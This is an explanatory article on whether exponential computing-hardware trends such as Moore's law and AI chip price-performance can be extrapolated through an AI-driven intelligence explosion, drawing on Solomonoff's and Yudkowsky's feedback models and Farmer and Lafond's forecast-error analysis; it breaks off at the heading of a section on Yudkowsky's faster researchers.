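# Whether exponential hardware trends can be extrapolated through an intelligence explosion

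## What the hardware trends are and what an intelligence explosion would do

Computing hardware has improved roughly exponentially since the early 1960s, and people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) often extrapolate that trend. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine capability that comes from AI systems improving AI. Human engineers produced the historical trend. If machines took over that work and ran on the chips they designed, each better chip would make the chip designers faster or more numerous, and hardware might no longer improve at the old pace. Forecasters disagree about whether the trend would still be a usable guide then.

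### What the curves measure

A computer chip is a small piece of silicon that holds transistors, which are electrical switches. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It began as a claim about manufacturing cost. Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, saw that putting more components on a circuit made each component cheaper, until defects ruined so many circuits that the cost per component rose again. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) put the cheapest number of components per circuit at 50, estimated that this number was doubling every year, and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. He had little evidence for the trend, only a line through five points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965: "Moore's Law" Predicts the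 Future of Integrated Circuits*. The museum adds that Moore later slowed the estimate to a doubling every two years, and that the engineer Carver Mead gave the projection its name.

A transistor count doesn't measure how much arithmetic a chip can do. The usual unit for that is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers that can have a fractional part. The size of a job, such as training an AI model, is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a machine is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Price-performance is the number of FLOP/s that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts price-performance for GPUs, the highly parallel chips on which most AI training runs.

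According to the research organisation Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times the launch price of the company's 2016 P100, in 2025 dollars, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar spent on it buys about 37 times as much computing. Such comparisons depend on how computing is measured. Our World in Data counts operations on 32-bit numbers, while Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations by the number of bits in the numbers it handles, which puts chips for coarse and for precise arithmetic on one scale. Both use theoretical peak speeds, and real programs can fall well short of those.

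"Moore's law" often stands for any of these curves. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated it as a doubling of processor speed every eighteen months. In *Lithography and the future of Moore's law*, Moore (1995) observed that the name had come to cover almost anything in the semiconductor industry that forms a straight line on semi-log paper, where steady percentage growth looks straight. In a later chapter, Moore wrote that people had since applied it to nearly any exponential change in technology.

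It matters which hardware trend is being extrapolated, because the trends grow at very different rates. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that AI chip performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every 9 months, and the computing used to train frontier language models doubles every 5.2 months. Ten more years at those rates would multiply the three quantities by about 50, 10,000 and 10 million. Much of the gap comes from spending, since a company can double its computing power by buying twice as many chips, even if the chips don't improve. Arguments about faster chip research therefore apply most directly to transistor counts and price-performance, and only indirectly to the faster-growing trends.

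### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Growth is exponential when its doubling time stays constant, and hyperbolic when its doubling time shrinks fast enough that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. The table compares two technologies that both take two years to double the first time. The first keeps doubling every two years, while each later doubling of the second takes half as long as the one before.

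| Doublings completed | Level (start = 1) | Years elapsed, exponential | Years elapsed, hyperbolic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 3.996 |

The columns agree for the first two years. After that, the hyperbolic doublings get closer and closer to the four-year mark without reaching it, because 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on adds up to 4. The twentieth doubling, which brings the level to about a million, would end two minutes before the four-year mark, whereas the exponential schedule would take forty years to reach that level. A smooth curve through the hyperbolic points is 4/(4 − *t*), where *t* is the number of years since the start. The rate of gain on this curve is proportional to the square of the current level, rather than to the level itself as on an exponential curve.

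Growth can accelerate without being hyperbolic. If successive doublings took 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 years and so on, each would be quicker than the last, but the total time would still increase without limit, so growth would never reach infinity at a finite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues that AI improving AI is more likely to produce this kind of growth, which is faster than any exponential, than hyperbolic growth, because each trip around the feedback loop takes some minimum time.

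Ord also doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. People who use a hyperbola mean that it fits better than an exponential for a while, until some limit takes over. Even that limited period could matter a great deal. A process that followed the last column for ten doublings and then stopped would improve a thousandfold in four years instead of twenty.

### Good's argument

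The statistician I. J. Good introduced the term "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

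The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, filled in the step that makes the process repeat. Suppose people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. It can design a better machine than any that people could design, and since people designed it, it can design one better than itself. Its successor can do the same, and so on. This amounts to an explosion only if the gains don't dwindle from one generation to the next. Chalmers later called the required premise the proportionality thesis: a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems one can design. Much of the argument since 1965 has been about whether anything like this thesis is true.

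Chalmers distinguishes this from a "speed explosion", in which machines run faster because their chips improve but never become more intelligent than people. Either could happen without the other. The speed explosion is more closely tied to hardware trends, and the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described it in 1985 with essentially the schedule in the last column of the table.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky stresses that a general economic speed-up is a third, separate thing. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, models machines that at first do only the few jobs where computers have the strongest advantage and eventually do most jobs. When computers can replace skilled workers, an economy can add workers as fast as it can build computers. In the version that Yudkowsky discusses, the workers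 are scanned human brains running as software, and the world economy eventually doubles in a matter of months. But no worker in the model is smarter than an existing person, and none invents a smarter successor.

An intelligence explosion also doesn't have to start with hardware. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops: AI writes better AI software, AI designs better chips, and AI and robots build more chips. They expect the software loop to start first, because training a new model takes about three months while building a fab (a factory that makes chips) takes years. So AI could become much more capable for some time while chip price-performance stayed on its existing trend.

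### Subjective time and effective compute

Subjective time is time as counted by a mind's own thinking, so a mind running at double speed lives two subjective years per calendar year. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) notes that if a simulated society and its simulated surroundings sped up together, the inhabitants would notice only if they looked at the physical world, which would seem to slow down. Much of chip research takes place in the physical world, in laboratories and fabs, so a very fast researcher might spend a good deal of subjective time waiting.

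The idea entered the debate about hardware through a short passage that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996 and that Hutter reproduces. The passage says first that computing speed doubles every two years, then that it doubles every two years of work, and finally that it doubles every two subjective years of work. For a human engineer the three statements are equivalent. For an AI engineer that runs on the improving chips, the last one implies that successive doublings take two years, one year, six months and three months. In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky (1998) denied that this scenario was plausible, because nothing justified continuing the doubling time forever or assuming that AIs would have exactly human abilities. Yudkowsky meant the scenario to illustrate positive feedback, and kept the weaker claim that the human progress curve no longer applies once AIs can affect the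 speed of progress.

AI systems also gain thinking capacity from more efficient software, not just faster chips. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by gains in software efficiency. If a laboratory gets ten times as many operations from its chips, and better algorithms reach the same result with a tenth of the operations, its effective compute rises a hundredfold, or two orders of magnitude (factors of ten). In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tracked how fast the price of a given score on AI tests fell, divided out the fall in hardware prices, and estimated that software efficiency improves about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this with two other estimates and finds that they closely agree, with the computing needed for a fixed result halving every six to eight months. If software efficiency triples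 each year and chip performance per dollar grows 49%, Epoch AI's figure, a dollar would buy about 4.5 times as much effective compute each year, with software contributing more than hardware.

Ord uses the same product, computing power times efficiency, to measure the size of an AI workforce. Eight times the effective compute could run one AI researcher at eight times the speed, or eight researchers at the original speed. Both multiply research effort, meaning the number of researchers or their machine equivalent, by eight. Only the first gives a researcher more subjective time per calendar year. The two might also yield different amounts of progress, since eight researchers can duplicate one another's work.

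### What the chart leaves undecided

Long-run trends in price-performance are plotted against calendar years, and they all come from a period in which human engineers did the research at human speed. Their tools changed enormously, but Yudkowsky (2013) points out that essentially constant human brains are behind all the technological progress on record. The data therefore fit "doubles every two calendar years" and "doubles every two subjective years of research" equally well. If researchers ran at ten times human speed, the first reading would forecast the next doubling in 24 months and the second in 2.4 months. More data from the human era cannot show which is right. Hutter observes that if the subjective reading is correct, Moore's law (by which he means a doubling of computing power every eighteen months) in a sense predicts its own breakdown, through acceleration instead of the slowdown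 that people usually expect.

Although researchers worked at a constant speed, Yudkowsky notes that Intel put exponentially more researcher-hours and money into successive generations of processors. Progress may therefore also depend on total research effort, with the trend staying exponential only because that effort kept growing. If so, how much a faster workforce would change the trend depends on how steeply the difficulty of further progress is rising.

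That leaves three possible answers to what the curve does once machines do the research.

Price-performance may keep doubling on about the same calendar schedule during an intelligence explosion. This could happen because chips become harder to improve about as fast as researchers become more capable, or because factories and experiments limit the pace of progress, so faster thinking saves little time. A well-known chart by the inventor Ray Kurzweil extends the trend straight past the arrival of machines far more powerful than human brains.

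Growth may speed up, with doublings that take less calendar time than before. The change could be mild, as in a scenario Yudkowsky calls "intelligence combustion", where growth shifts gradually to a faster exponential as AIs take over more and more of the world's mental work. It could also be sharp, with a period of growth that looks hyperbolic. Ord describes a path on which growth starts at the human-speed exponential, accelerates as machines shorten the feedback loop, settles into a much faster exponential when the loop can't get any shorter, and finally levels off.

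Growth may also fall below the trend line, because physical limits, cost or difficulty slow progress despite a much larger research effort. In Yudkowsky's "intelligence fizzle", an extreme case, each further gain in performance takes exponentially more computing, faster chips accomplish little that the previous generation could not, and chipmakers no longer have a reason to pay for new fabs.

These outcomes could follow one another, as they do on Ord's path. Progress could also fall below the trend line even if AI speeds up research. Suppose human engineers alone would have slowed to one doubling every six years, and AI researchers manage one every three. AI would have doubled the pace of progress, but a forecaster who extrapolated the old two-year doubling time would still have predicted too much.

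## How well the exponential trends in computing have held

Transistor counts, clock speeds, the cost of a transistor and the amount of computing a dollar buys have each changed exponentially for long stretches, but at rates that shifted every decade or two. Clock speeds have stopped rising, and the cost of a transistor has probably stopped falling. Anyone extending a trend through an intelligence explosion therefore has to choose both which measure to use and which years to fit.

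### Moore's two forecasts

Moore's 1965 projection came true. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) found that the number of components on the most complex chips had roughly doubled every year since 1959, a rise of about 65,000-fold. Chip area had grown about 20-fold, and finer lines packed about 32 times as many components into a given area. Together these gave a factor of 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness". Designers had learned to use more of the silicon for working components and less for wiring and insulation.

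Moore saw no reason for chips to stop growing or for lines to stop shrinking, but the newest memory designs had almost no wasted space left. He expected cleverer design to increase the number of components per chip by at most another factor of four. He therefore forecast that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the 1970s, and that chips would hold several million components within ten years.

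If the old trend had continued, a 1985 chip would have held about 67 million components. The forecast of doubling every two years from 1975 gives about 2 million. One-megabit memory chips of the mid-1980s held roughly that many, with a transistor and a capacitor for each bit. Processors have a less regular layout and lagged well behind. An Intel Pentium of 1995 had nearly 5 million transistors, according to the Computer History Museum. The forecast was therefore about right for memory and about ten years early for processors. Moore's forecast was better than an extrapolation of the old curve because he asked what had produced the curve, although he still extrapolated the two factors he had no reason to doubt.

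### The cost of computing since 1850

The longest record of computing costs is *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, by the economist Nordhaus (2007), which compares 253 devices, from mechanical adding machines to the servers of 2006. Its unit of computing power is the speed of a person with pencil and paper who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two such numbers in eighty. No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so Nordhaus linked addition times for the early devices to instruction rates for the first electronic computers, and those to suites of real programs for recent ones. He warns that the figures from before 1945 may contain large errors.

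On this measure, the inflation-adjusted cost of computing fell by a factor of about 7 trillion between 1850 and 2006. Nearly all of the fall came after the trend broke sharply, which Nordhaus dates to about 1944. Before then, computing improved by around 3% a year, roughly as fast as the rest of the economy. Rapid progress began with relays and vacuum tubes, two decades before Moore's paper, and continued through transistors and then microprocessors. That history is the best reason to expect the trend to continue after any particular technology is replaced.

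The pace was uneven, though. Computing per dollar doubled about every 1.9 years from 1945 to 1980 and every 1.1 years after that. Extending the postwar trend from 1980 to 2006 would have underestimated computing per dollar by a factor of about a thousand. Nordhaus also found slower growth in the 1960s and 1970s and could not explain it.

The economists Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended this approach to 2022, using industry-standard processor tests and the prices of individual chips. The table converts both studies' rates from logarithms in different bases into ordinary yearly gains.

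| Period | What the series covers | Yearly gain in computing per dollar | Doubling time (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1945–55 | Whole computers (Nordhaus) | 57% | 1.5 |
| 1955–65 | Whole computers | 53% | 1.6 |
| 1965–75 | Whole computers | 44% | 1.9 |
| 1975–85 | Whole computers | 24% | 3.2 |
| 1985–95 | Whole computers | 110% | 0.9 |
| 1995–2006 | Whole computers | 84% | 1.1 |
| 2000–05 | General-purpose processors (Coyle and Hampton) | 57% | 1.5 |
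| 2005–15 | General-purpose processors | 23% | 3.4 |
| 2015–22 | General-purpose processors | 3% | 21 |
| 2006–15 | GPUs (Coyle and Hampton) | 39% | 2.1 |
| 2015–22 | GPUs | 21% | 3.7 |

The two studies measure different things, so the jump between the sixth and seventh rows means little. But the slowdown within the processor series is large. A dollar spent on general-purpose processors in 2022 bought about 10 times as much performance as in 2005. This time, a forecaster extrapolating the pace of 2000 to 2005 would have been too optimistic, predicting a gain of about 2,000-fold, or about 200 times the actual gain. The 21-year doubling time is unreliable because it averages four tests, one of which shows computing becoming more expensive.

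### Dennard scaling and the end of faster clocks

Until about 2004, shrinking transistors made them faster without making them run hotter. Moore had noted in 1965 that a smaller structure can run faster on the same power per unit area, and in the 1970s the IBM engineer Robert Dennard worked out the rule now called Dennard scaling.

If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor, and its operating voltage, to 0.7 of the old value, the transistor takes up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5) and can switch about 1.4 times as often. The power it draws is proportional to its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt) times the square of the voltage times the switching frequency, so it falls to about half its old value (0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4 ≈ 0.5). Twice as many transistors can therefore fit on the chip and run 1.4 times faster without the chip giving off more heat.

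Dennard scaling helped produce decades of faster clocks. In Nordhaus's data, the median clock speed rose from 8 million cycles per second in the 1980s to 182 million in the 1990s and 1.8 billion in 2000 to 2006. But the rule only works if the voltage keeps falling, and at very low voltages transistors leak current even when switched off. Once engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, packing in more transistors and running them faster produced more heat. Coyle and Hampton date the end of Dennard scaling to around 2004, and clock speeds stalled soon afterwards.

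Manufacturers responded by putting several processors, or cores, on each chip. Extra cores help with work that can be split into parallel pieces but do little for a task whose steps must follow one another. In Coyle and Hampton's data, processors improved more slowly after 2005 at finishing one task quickly, while the number of tasks they could finish in a given time kept growing at about the old rate until 2015. Bostrom's version of Moore's law, in which processor speed doubles every eighteen months, failed at this point even though transistor counts kept rising. Hardware progress since then has favoured running more programs at once over running each one faster, which affects whether better chips would make an AI that does research think faster or let more such AIs run at once.

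How much growth in computing per dollar slowed overall depends on how heavily GPUs are weighted. Coyle and Hampton had no figures for how much people used each type of chip, so they tried several weightings. Computing per dollar grew about 4% a year from 2015 to 2022 if GPUs made up 5% of the mix by 2022, and 21% a year if they made up half.

### Density and cost per transistor

Chipmakers introduce manufacturing processes in generations. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, gives them names such as N3 and N2. The numbers once referred to a length in nanometres, but they no longer correspond to any part of the transistor. TSMC reports that N2 fits more than 1.15 times as many transistors per unit area as its 3-nanometre process. The 3-nanometre process entered mass production in late 2022 and N2 in the second half of 2025, according to *TSMC's N2 process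 has a major advantage over Intel's 18A* from Tom's Hardware. Over that period, a doubling every two years would have multiplied density by more than 2.5.

Transistors in logic circuits have kept shrinking more readily than those in SRAM, the fast memory on the same chip. TSMC's SRAM density rose from 25 megabits per square millimetre in its 7-nanometre process, according to SemiWiki, to 32 in its 5-nanometre process (N5), according to Lammers of Semiconductor Digest. James reports in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details* that memory cells in N3E, the cheaper version of the 3-nanometre process, are no smaller than in N5. The 2-nanometre process (N2) raises the density to about 38. Intel's SRAM density rose from 27.8 in its Intel 4 process to 31.8 in the later 18A, according to Tom's Hardware.

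Even the density improvement at N2 may not come from smaller cells. LaPedus, in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, gives a cell size of 0.021 square micrometres, the same as in N3E, and says TSMC gained density by trimming the circuitry around the cells. Tom's Hardware lists a smaller cell of 0.0175 square micrometres. LaPedus's figure is more likely to be right, because it comes with details from TSMC's own presentation, while 0.0175 is the size one would get by working backwards from the density and assuming that the surrounding circuitry takes up its usual share of the area.

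Moore's original argument was about cost, and the record on cost is worse. The price of a transistor depends on what a wafer, the silicon disc from which a fab cuts chips, costs and how many transistors fit on it. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) puts a 3-nanometre wafer at about $20,000 and relays a report that 2-nanometre (N2) wafers cost 10 to 20% more. With 15% more transistors per wafer, each transistor would cost between 4% less and 4% more. Sims, in *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%*, relays a price of $30,000 per wafer, which would make each transistor about 30% more expensive. Neither figure allows any real saving, whereas the purpose of shrinking transistors was once to save about half in each generation.

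These are TSMC's prices, which include its profit. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates manufacturing costs instead. In Bajarin's model, a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 to make on N5 and about $11 on A16, the process after N2, because equipment costs more and a larger share of big chips are defective. Bajarin treats the $11 figure as the middle of a wide range and is more confident that the cost rises than in how much it rises. He also says the cost had already been nearly flat for years. According to figures from the Google engineer Milind Shah, described on the website Live in the Future, the plateau began with the 28-nanometre process in 2012.

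The chip analyst Dan Hutcheson also concludes, in *The Chip Insider®*, that the classic version of Moore's law is broken. With inflation at 4% a year, costs rise 8.2% over two years, so if density improves by only 7% in that time, the cost per transistor rises. In inflation-adjusted dollars, though, the same transistor would be slightly cheaper. The conclusion therefore depends on Hutcheson's further point that more complicated processes raise costs faster than general inflation does.

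A company can still sell a product with twice as many transistors by making the chip larger or joining several pieces of silicon together. Moore's law in the strict sense can continue this way for some time, but the buyer pays for the extra silicon.

### Price-performance of AI chips

AI chips have continued to deliver more computing per dollar, mainly because designers get more arithmetic out of each transistor. They fill the chip with circuits that only multiply matrices, the operation that dominates AI work, and they use numbers with fewer digits.

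Epoch AI's researchers fitted one line through 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021 and found that price-performance doubled every 2.46 years. It doubled every 2.07 years for the models that machine-learning researchers typically used and every 2.95 years for the most powerful GPUs. Coyle and Hampton found a slowdown in the same data that a single line doesn't show. When they let the slope change in 2015, price-performance doubled every 2.1 years before then and every 3.7 years afterward, which are the two GPU rates in the table above.

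In 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the performance per dollar of the AI chips companies bought from 2023 to 2025 grew 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36 to 66%, or a doubling time of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over most of the spending. Three years with one such changeover are weak evidence for a trend. The estimate also depends on the method, since comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year.

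The two studies measure different things, so their doubling times of 2.46 and 1.7 years do not show that progress sped up.

The older study counted operations on 32-bit numbers. Most AI work now uses 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit numbers and runs on the matrix circuits, which a 32-bit count largely misses. The newer estimate uses Epoch AI's bit-weighted count, which multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that can do 100 trillion 32-bit operations a second or 200 trillion 16-bit ones scores 3,200 trillion either way. Using lower-precision numbers therefore doesn't raise a chip's score by itself, but adding matrix circuits does.

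The studies also weight chips differently. The older one counts each model once, at its release date, regardless of sales. The newer one weights chips by the money spent on them each quarter, so the trend moves when buyers change what they buy. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's two Blackwell products accounted for nearly four-fifths of the spending and offered about 1.8 and 2.3 times the performance per dollar of the older H100. Google's TPU v6e offered 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar but accounted for under 3% of the spending. If Google's share had grown, the average would have risen even with no new chip designs.

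Part of the TPU's advantage comes from how Epoch AI priced it. Nvidia sells to outside customers, so its prices include a large profit margin. Google and Amazon mostly used their own chips, and Epoch AI priced these at what it cost to procure them from manufacturing partners. A chip with the same technology but a larger profit margin in its price would therefore look worse. The older study used only market prices for GPUs, so it did not mix the two kinds of price.

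Peak arithmetic speed also does not fully measure what a chip can do. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Engineers had improved the parts that limit agents, and a count of operations does not measure those improvements.

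### Better chips and bigger budgets

Most of the growth in total computing power has come from higher spending. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter grew at a rate of about six times a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Price-performance hardly changed in 2023, so almost all of that year's growth came from higher spending. Quarterly spending, summed from Epoch AI's table in 2025 dollars, rose from about $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $16 billion in the last quarter of that year and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. The 2.5-fold yearly growth since 2024 is the product of a roughly 1.5-fold improvement in price-performance and a roughly 1.7-fold increase in spending.

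Sales growth may have slowed further, but Epoch AI notes that the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, appears in the sales figures.

The growth of individual machines divides in a similar way. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that in the leading AI supercomputers, the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year, so total performance grew 2.5-fold a year. Its example is xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 AI chips in 2024, whereas systems with more than 10,000 were rare in 2019. Newer chips also cost more, so performance per dollar has risen less than performance per chip.

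The computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown about 3.5-fold a year. The amount of computing each dollar buys has therefore grown about 1.4-fold a year. If budgets stopped growing and that rate held, training compute would grow by a factor of about 35 in ten years, instead of 10 million. Extrapolating the training trend therefore mostly means forecasting how much companies will be willing and able to spend.

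### How accurate extrapolation has been

Bostrom's 1997 paper estimated that human-level intelligence would need between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second. It predicted that machines would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024 if Moore's law (by which he meant the growth in processor speed) continued. On the standard test for ranking supercomputers, IBM's BlueGene/L passed 10^14 in 2005, and Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, passed 10^17 in 2018. Both dates fall within the predicted ranges. But the growth in individual processor speed that the forecast relied on had stalled by then, and the machines reached these figures by using more processors in parallel.

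Individual successes are weak evidence of how reliable extrapolation is in general. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested it on 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer. They picked a past date, fitted a trend using only the few years before it, and compared the forecast with what happened.

Their model treats the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the log cost changes by a fixed amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock whose typical size is K. The shocks are permanent. If a technology has a bad year, the model expects it to resume its old rate of improvement from the new, higher cost, and not to catch up with the old line. A forecaster who estimates the drift from *m* past yearly changes and looks τ years ahead should then expect an error with variance

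K² × (τ + τ²/*m*).

The first term, τ, comes from the shocks that will accumulate between now and the target date. The second comes from error in the estimated drift. An error in the yearly rate causes a forecast error proportional to the horizon, so the variance it adds grows with the horizon squared. A longer record reduces this variance.

Farmer and Lafond's data for transistors cover 38 years, which gives 37 yearly changes. The log cost fell by 0.50 a year on average, so the cost halved about every 17 months, and K was 0.24. For a forecast ten years ahead:

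- The central forecast is a fall of 10 × 0.50 = 5.0 in log cost, which is a 148-fold fall in cost.
- The variance is 0.24² × (10 + 100/37), or about 0.73, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.86.
- Two standard deviations either way cover about 95% of outcomes. They amount to 1.71 in log cost, or a factor of 5.5, so the cost should fall by between 27-fold and 820-fold.

That range turned out to be too narrow. Across 6,391 test forecasts with horizons of up to 20 years, errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This is because shocks are correlated from year to year, so good years tend to follow good years. Farmer and Lafond's correction for this widens the ten-year range for transistors to between about 15-fold and 1,500-fold, equivalent to an average doubling time of between 11 months and 2.6 years.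 Even in ordinary times, then, the range for a ten-year extrapolation spans a factor of 100 for a technology with a long and unusually steady record.

A forecast is much less certain when the record is short. Epoch AI's series for AI chips covers about three yearly changes. With a record of three changes, the second term in the formula is 33 for a ten-year forecast, more than three times the first, so most of the uncertainty would come from not knowing the present trend.

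Prices can also move against a trend for a while without ending it. In 2026, demand from AI data centres made memory chips scarce and raised the prices of phones and computers. By April, according to Bajarin, buyers had claimed nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, the kind that sits next to AI chips, into 2028. Memory has been one of the fastest-improving technologies on record, with log cost falling by an average of 0.45 a year, but its shocks are also large, with a K of 0.38. On those figures, its cost should rise in about one year out of eight. A shortage of a year or two would therefore be well within the historical pattern.

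Shah's figures suggest that transistor costs did not fall in the decade after 2012. Such a plateau would lie more than four standard deviations from the forecast in the worked example, even with the wider errors. Forecasters who relied on the long record and its error bars would have been badly wrong, because the formula assumes that the drift never changes. Farmer and Lafond accept that trends sometimes break, but reply that, over many technologies, such breaks are too small and too rare to make forecasting useless. Their test may slightly overstate how well extrapolation works, because they began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no significant fall over the full record, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the time would not have known which ones to drop. Farmer and Lafond also found signs that progress was slower than the trend predicted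 at horizons beyond about eleven years. Human researchers made the progress in all 53 remaining technologies, so the error bars do not account for a change in who does the research.

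## What happens when researchers run on the computers they design

If machines did the chip research and ran on the chips they designed, each improvement in chips would speed up further research. Ray Solomonoff modeled this in 1985 with equations in which cheaper computing lets a laboratory buy more machine researchers. Yudkowsky kept the number of researchers fixed and made them faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec added machines gradually to a human workforce. In all three models, the usual exponential trend becomes a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date that is easy to calculate.

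### Solomonoff's growing research community

The equations in Solomonoff (1985), *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, begin at the point where a machine can solve problems about as well as a person in fields such as mathematics and science. Training the first such machine would be expensive, but copying what it had learned into another would cost very little, so each additional machine researcher would cost roughly as much as its hardware. Solomonoff assumed the price of that hardware would halve every four years.

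Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and let *x* be price-performance. Both equal 1 at the start. A fixed sum *R* goes into machine researchers each year. Then

d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

because the community grows by the money spent times what each dollar buys. *R* = 1 means that, at the starting price, one year's spending would buy as much research capacity as the whole human community has.

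The other equation describes how researchers improve computers:

d ln *x*/d*t* = *Ac*

The left side is the percentage growth rate of price-performance. Doubling the number of researchers doubles this rate and halves the doubling time. When *c* stays at 1, price-performance should double every four years, as in the old trend, so the constant *A* is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.1733.

To combine the two, rewrite the second equation as d*x*/d*t* = *Acx*. Dividing the first equation by this one cancels *x* and leaves d*c*/d*x* = *R*/(*Ac*), or *Ac* d*c* = *R* d*x*. Adding up both sides from the starting point gives *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 = *R*(*x* − 1). Since d*c*/d*t* is just *Rx*,

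d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*.

Once *c* is large, the community grows at a rate proportional to the square of its size, which is hyperbolic growth. The rate depends on the square because a larger community makes the price of computing fall faster, and cheaper computing lets the same budget add researchers faster.

Any positive budget leads to infinity eventually. The date is the integral of 1/(d*c*/d*t*) as *c* runs from 1 to infinity.

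| Yearly spending (*R*) | Solomonoff's date for infinity (years) | Date from direct integration (years) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.52 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.0 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.4 |

Each of Solomonoff's dates is about a tenth of a year too late, which doesn't affect the argument. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) repeats them unchanged.

Spending a hundred times less delays infinity by only 17 years. With a tiny budget, machines add almost nothing until the old trend makes them affordable. Each further tenfold cut then adds about 13 years, the time the old trend takes to improve price-performance tenfold. The date also depends on the trend's doubling time. The four-year doubling time was close to the 3.2 years that Nordhaus later measured for 1975 to 1985, a slow decade. If price-performance had been doubling every two years, infinity would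 arrive in 6.9 years instead of 11 for *R* = 0.1.

Solomonoff's example uses *R* = 0.1. He guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would have cost $100 billion. Forty years of the old trend would bring that down to $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from then on would be enough to reach infinity in eleven years.

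After finishing the paper, he came to doubt both guesses. The hardware for one brain might cost three to ten times as much as he had assumed. But matching the whole community might take much less hardware than he had thought, because the parts of one large machine could share ideas far more fully than separate scientists can by talking.

The next table follows the example year by year.

| Size of community (human community = 1) | Years elapsed | Price-performance (start = 1) | Doubling time of price-performance |
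| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 years |
| 2 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 2 years |
| 10 | 9.8 | 87 | 4.8 months |
| 100 | 10.9 | 8,700 | 15 days |
| 1,000 | 10.99 | 870,000 | 1.5 days |

If the machines did no chip research and price-performance stayed on the old trend, the same spending would make the community about 4.3 times its original size after eleven years, so any growth beyond that comes from the feedback.

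Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means that the equations stop being valid as they approach it. The weak point was the assumption that computing costs would keep falling exponentially. They had fallen that way only because engineers kept introducing radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits. He could see enough new technologies coming to continue the trend for several more orders of magnitude, but wrote that after those "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

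Solomonoff still thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in the eleven years. By the time it is 100 times its original size, price-performance has to be doubling every 15 days, whereas TSMC took about three years to move from one generation of its manufacturing process to the next. The hundredfold estimate therefore relies on the equations in exactly the range where he warned against trusting them. Tenfold growth requires much less extrapolation, since price-performance would then be doubling every five months or so.

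### Yudkowsky's faster researchers

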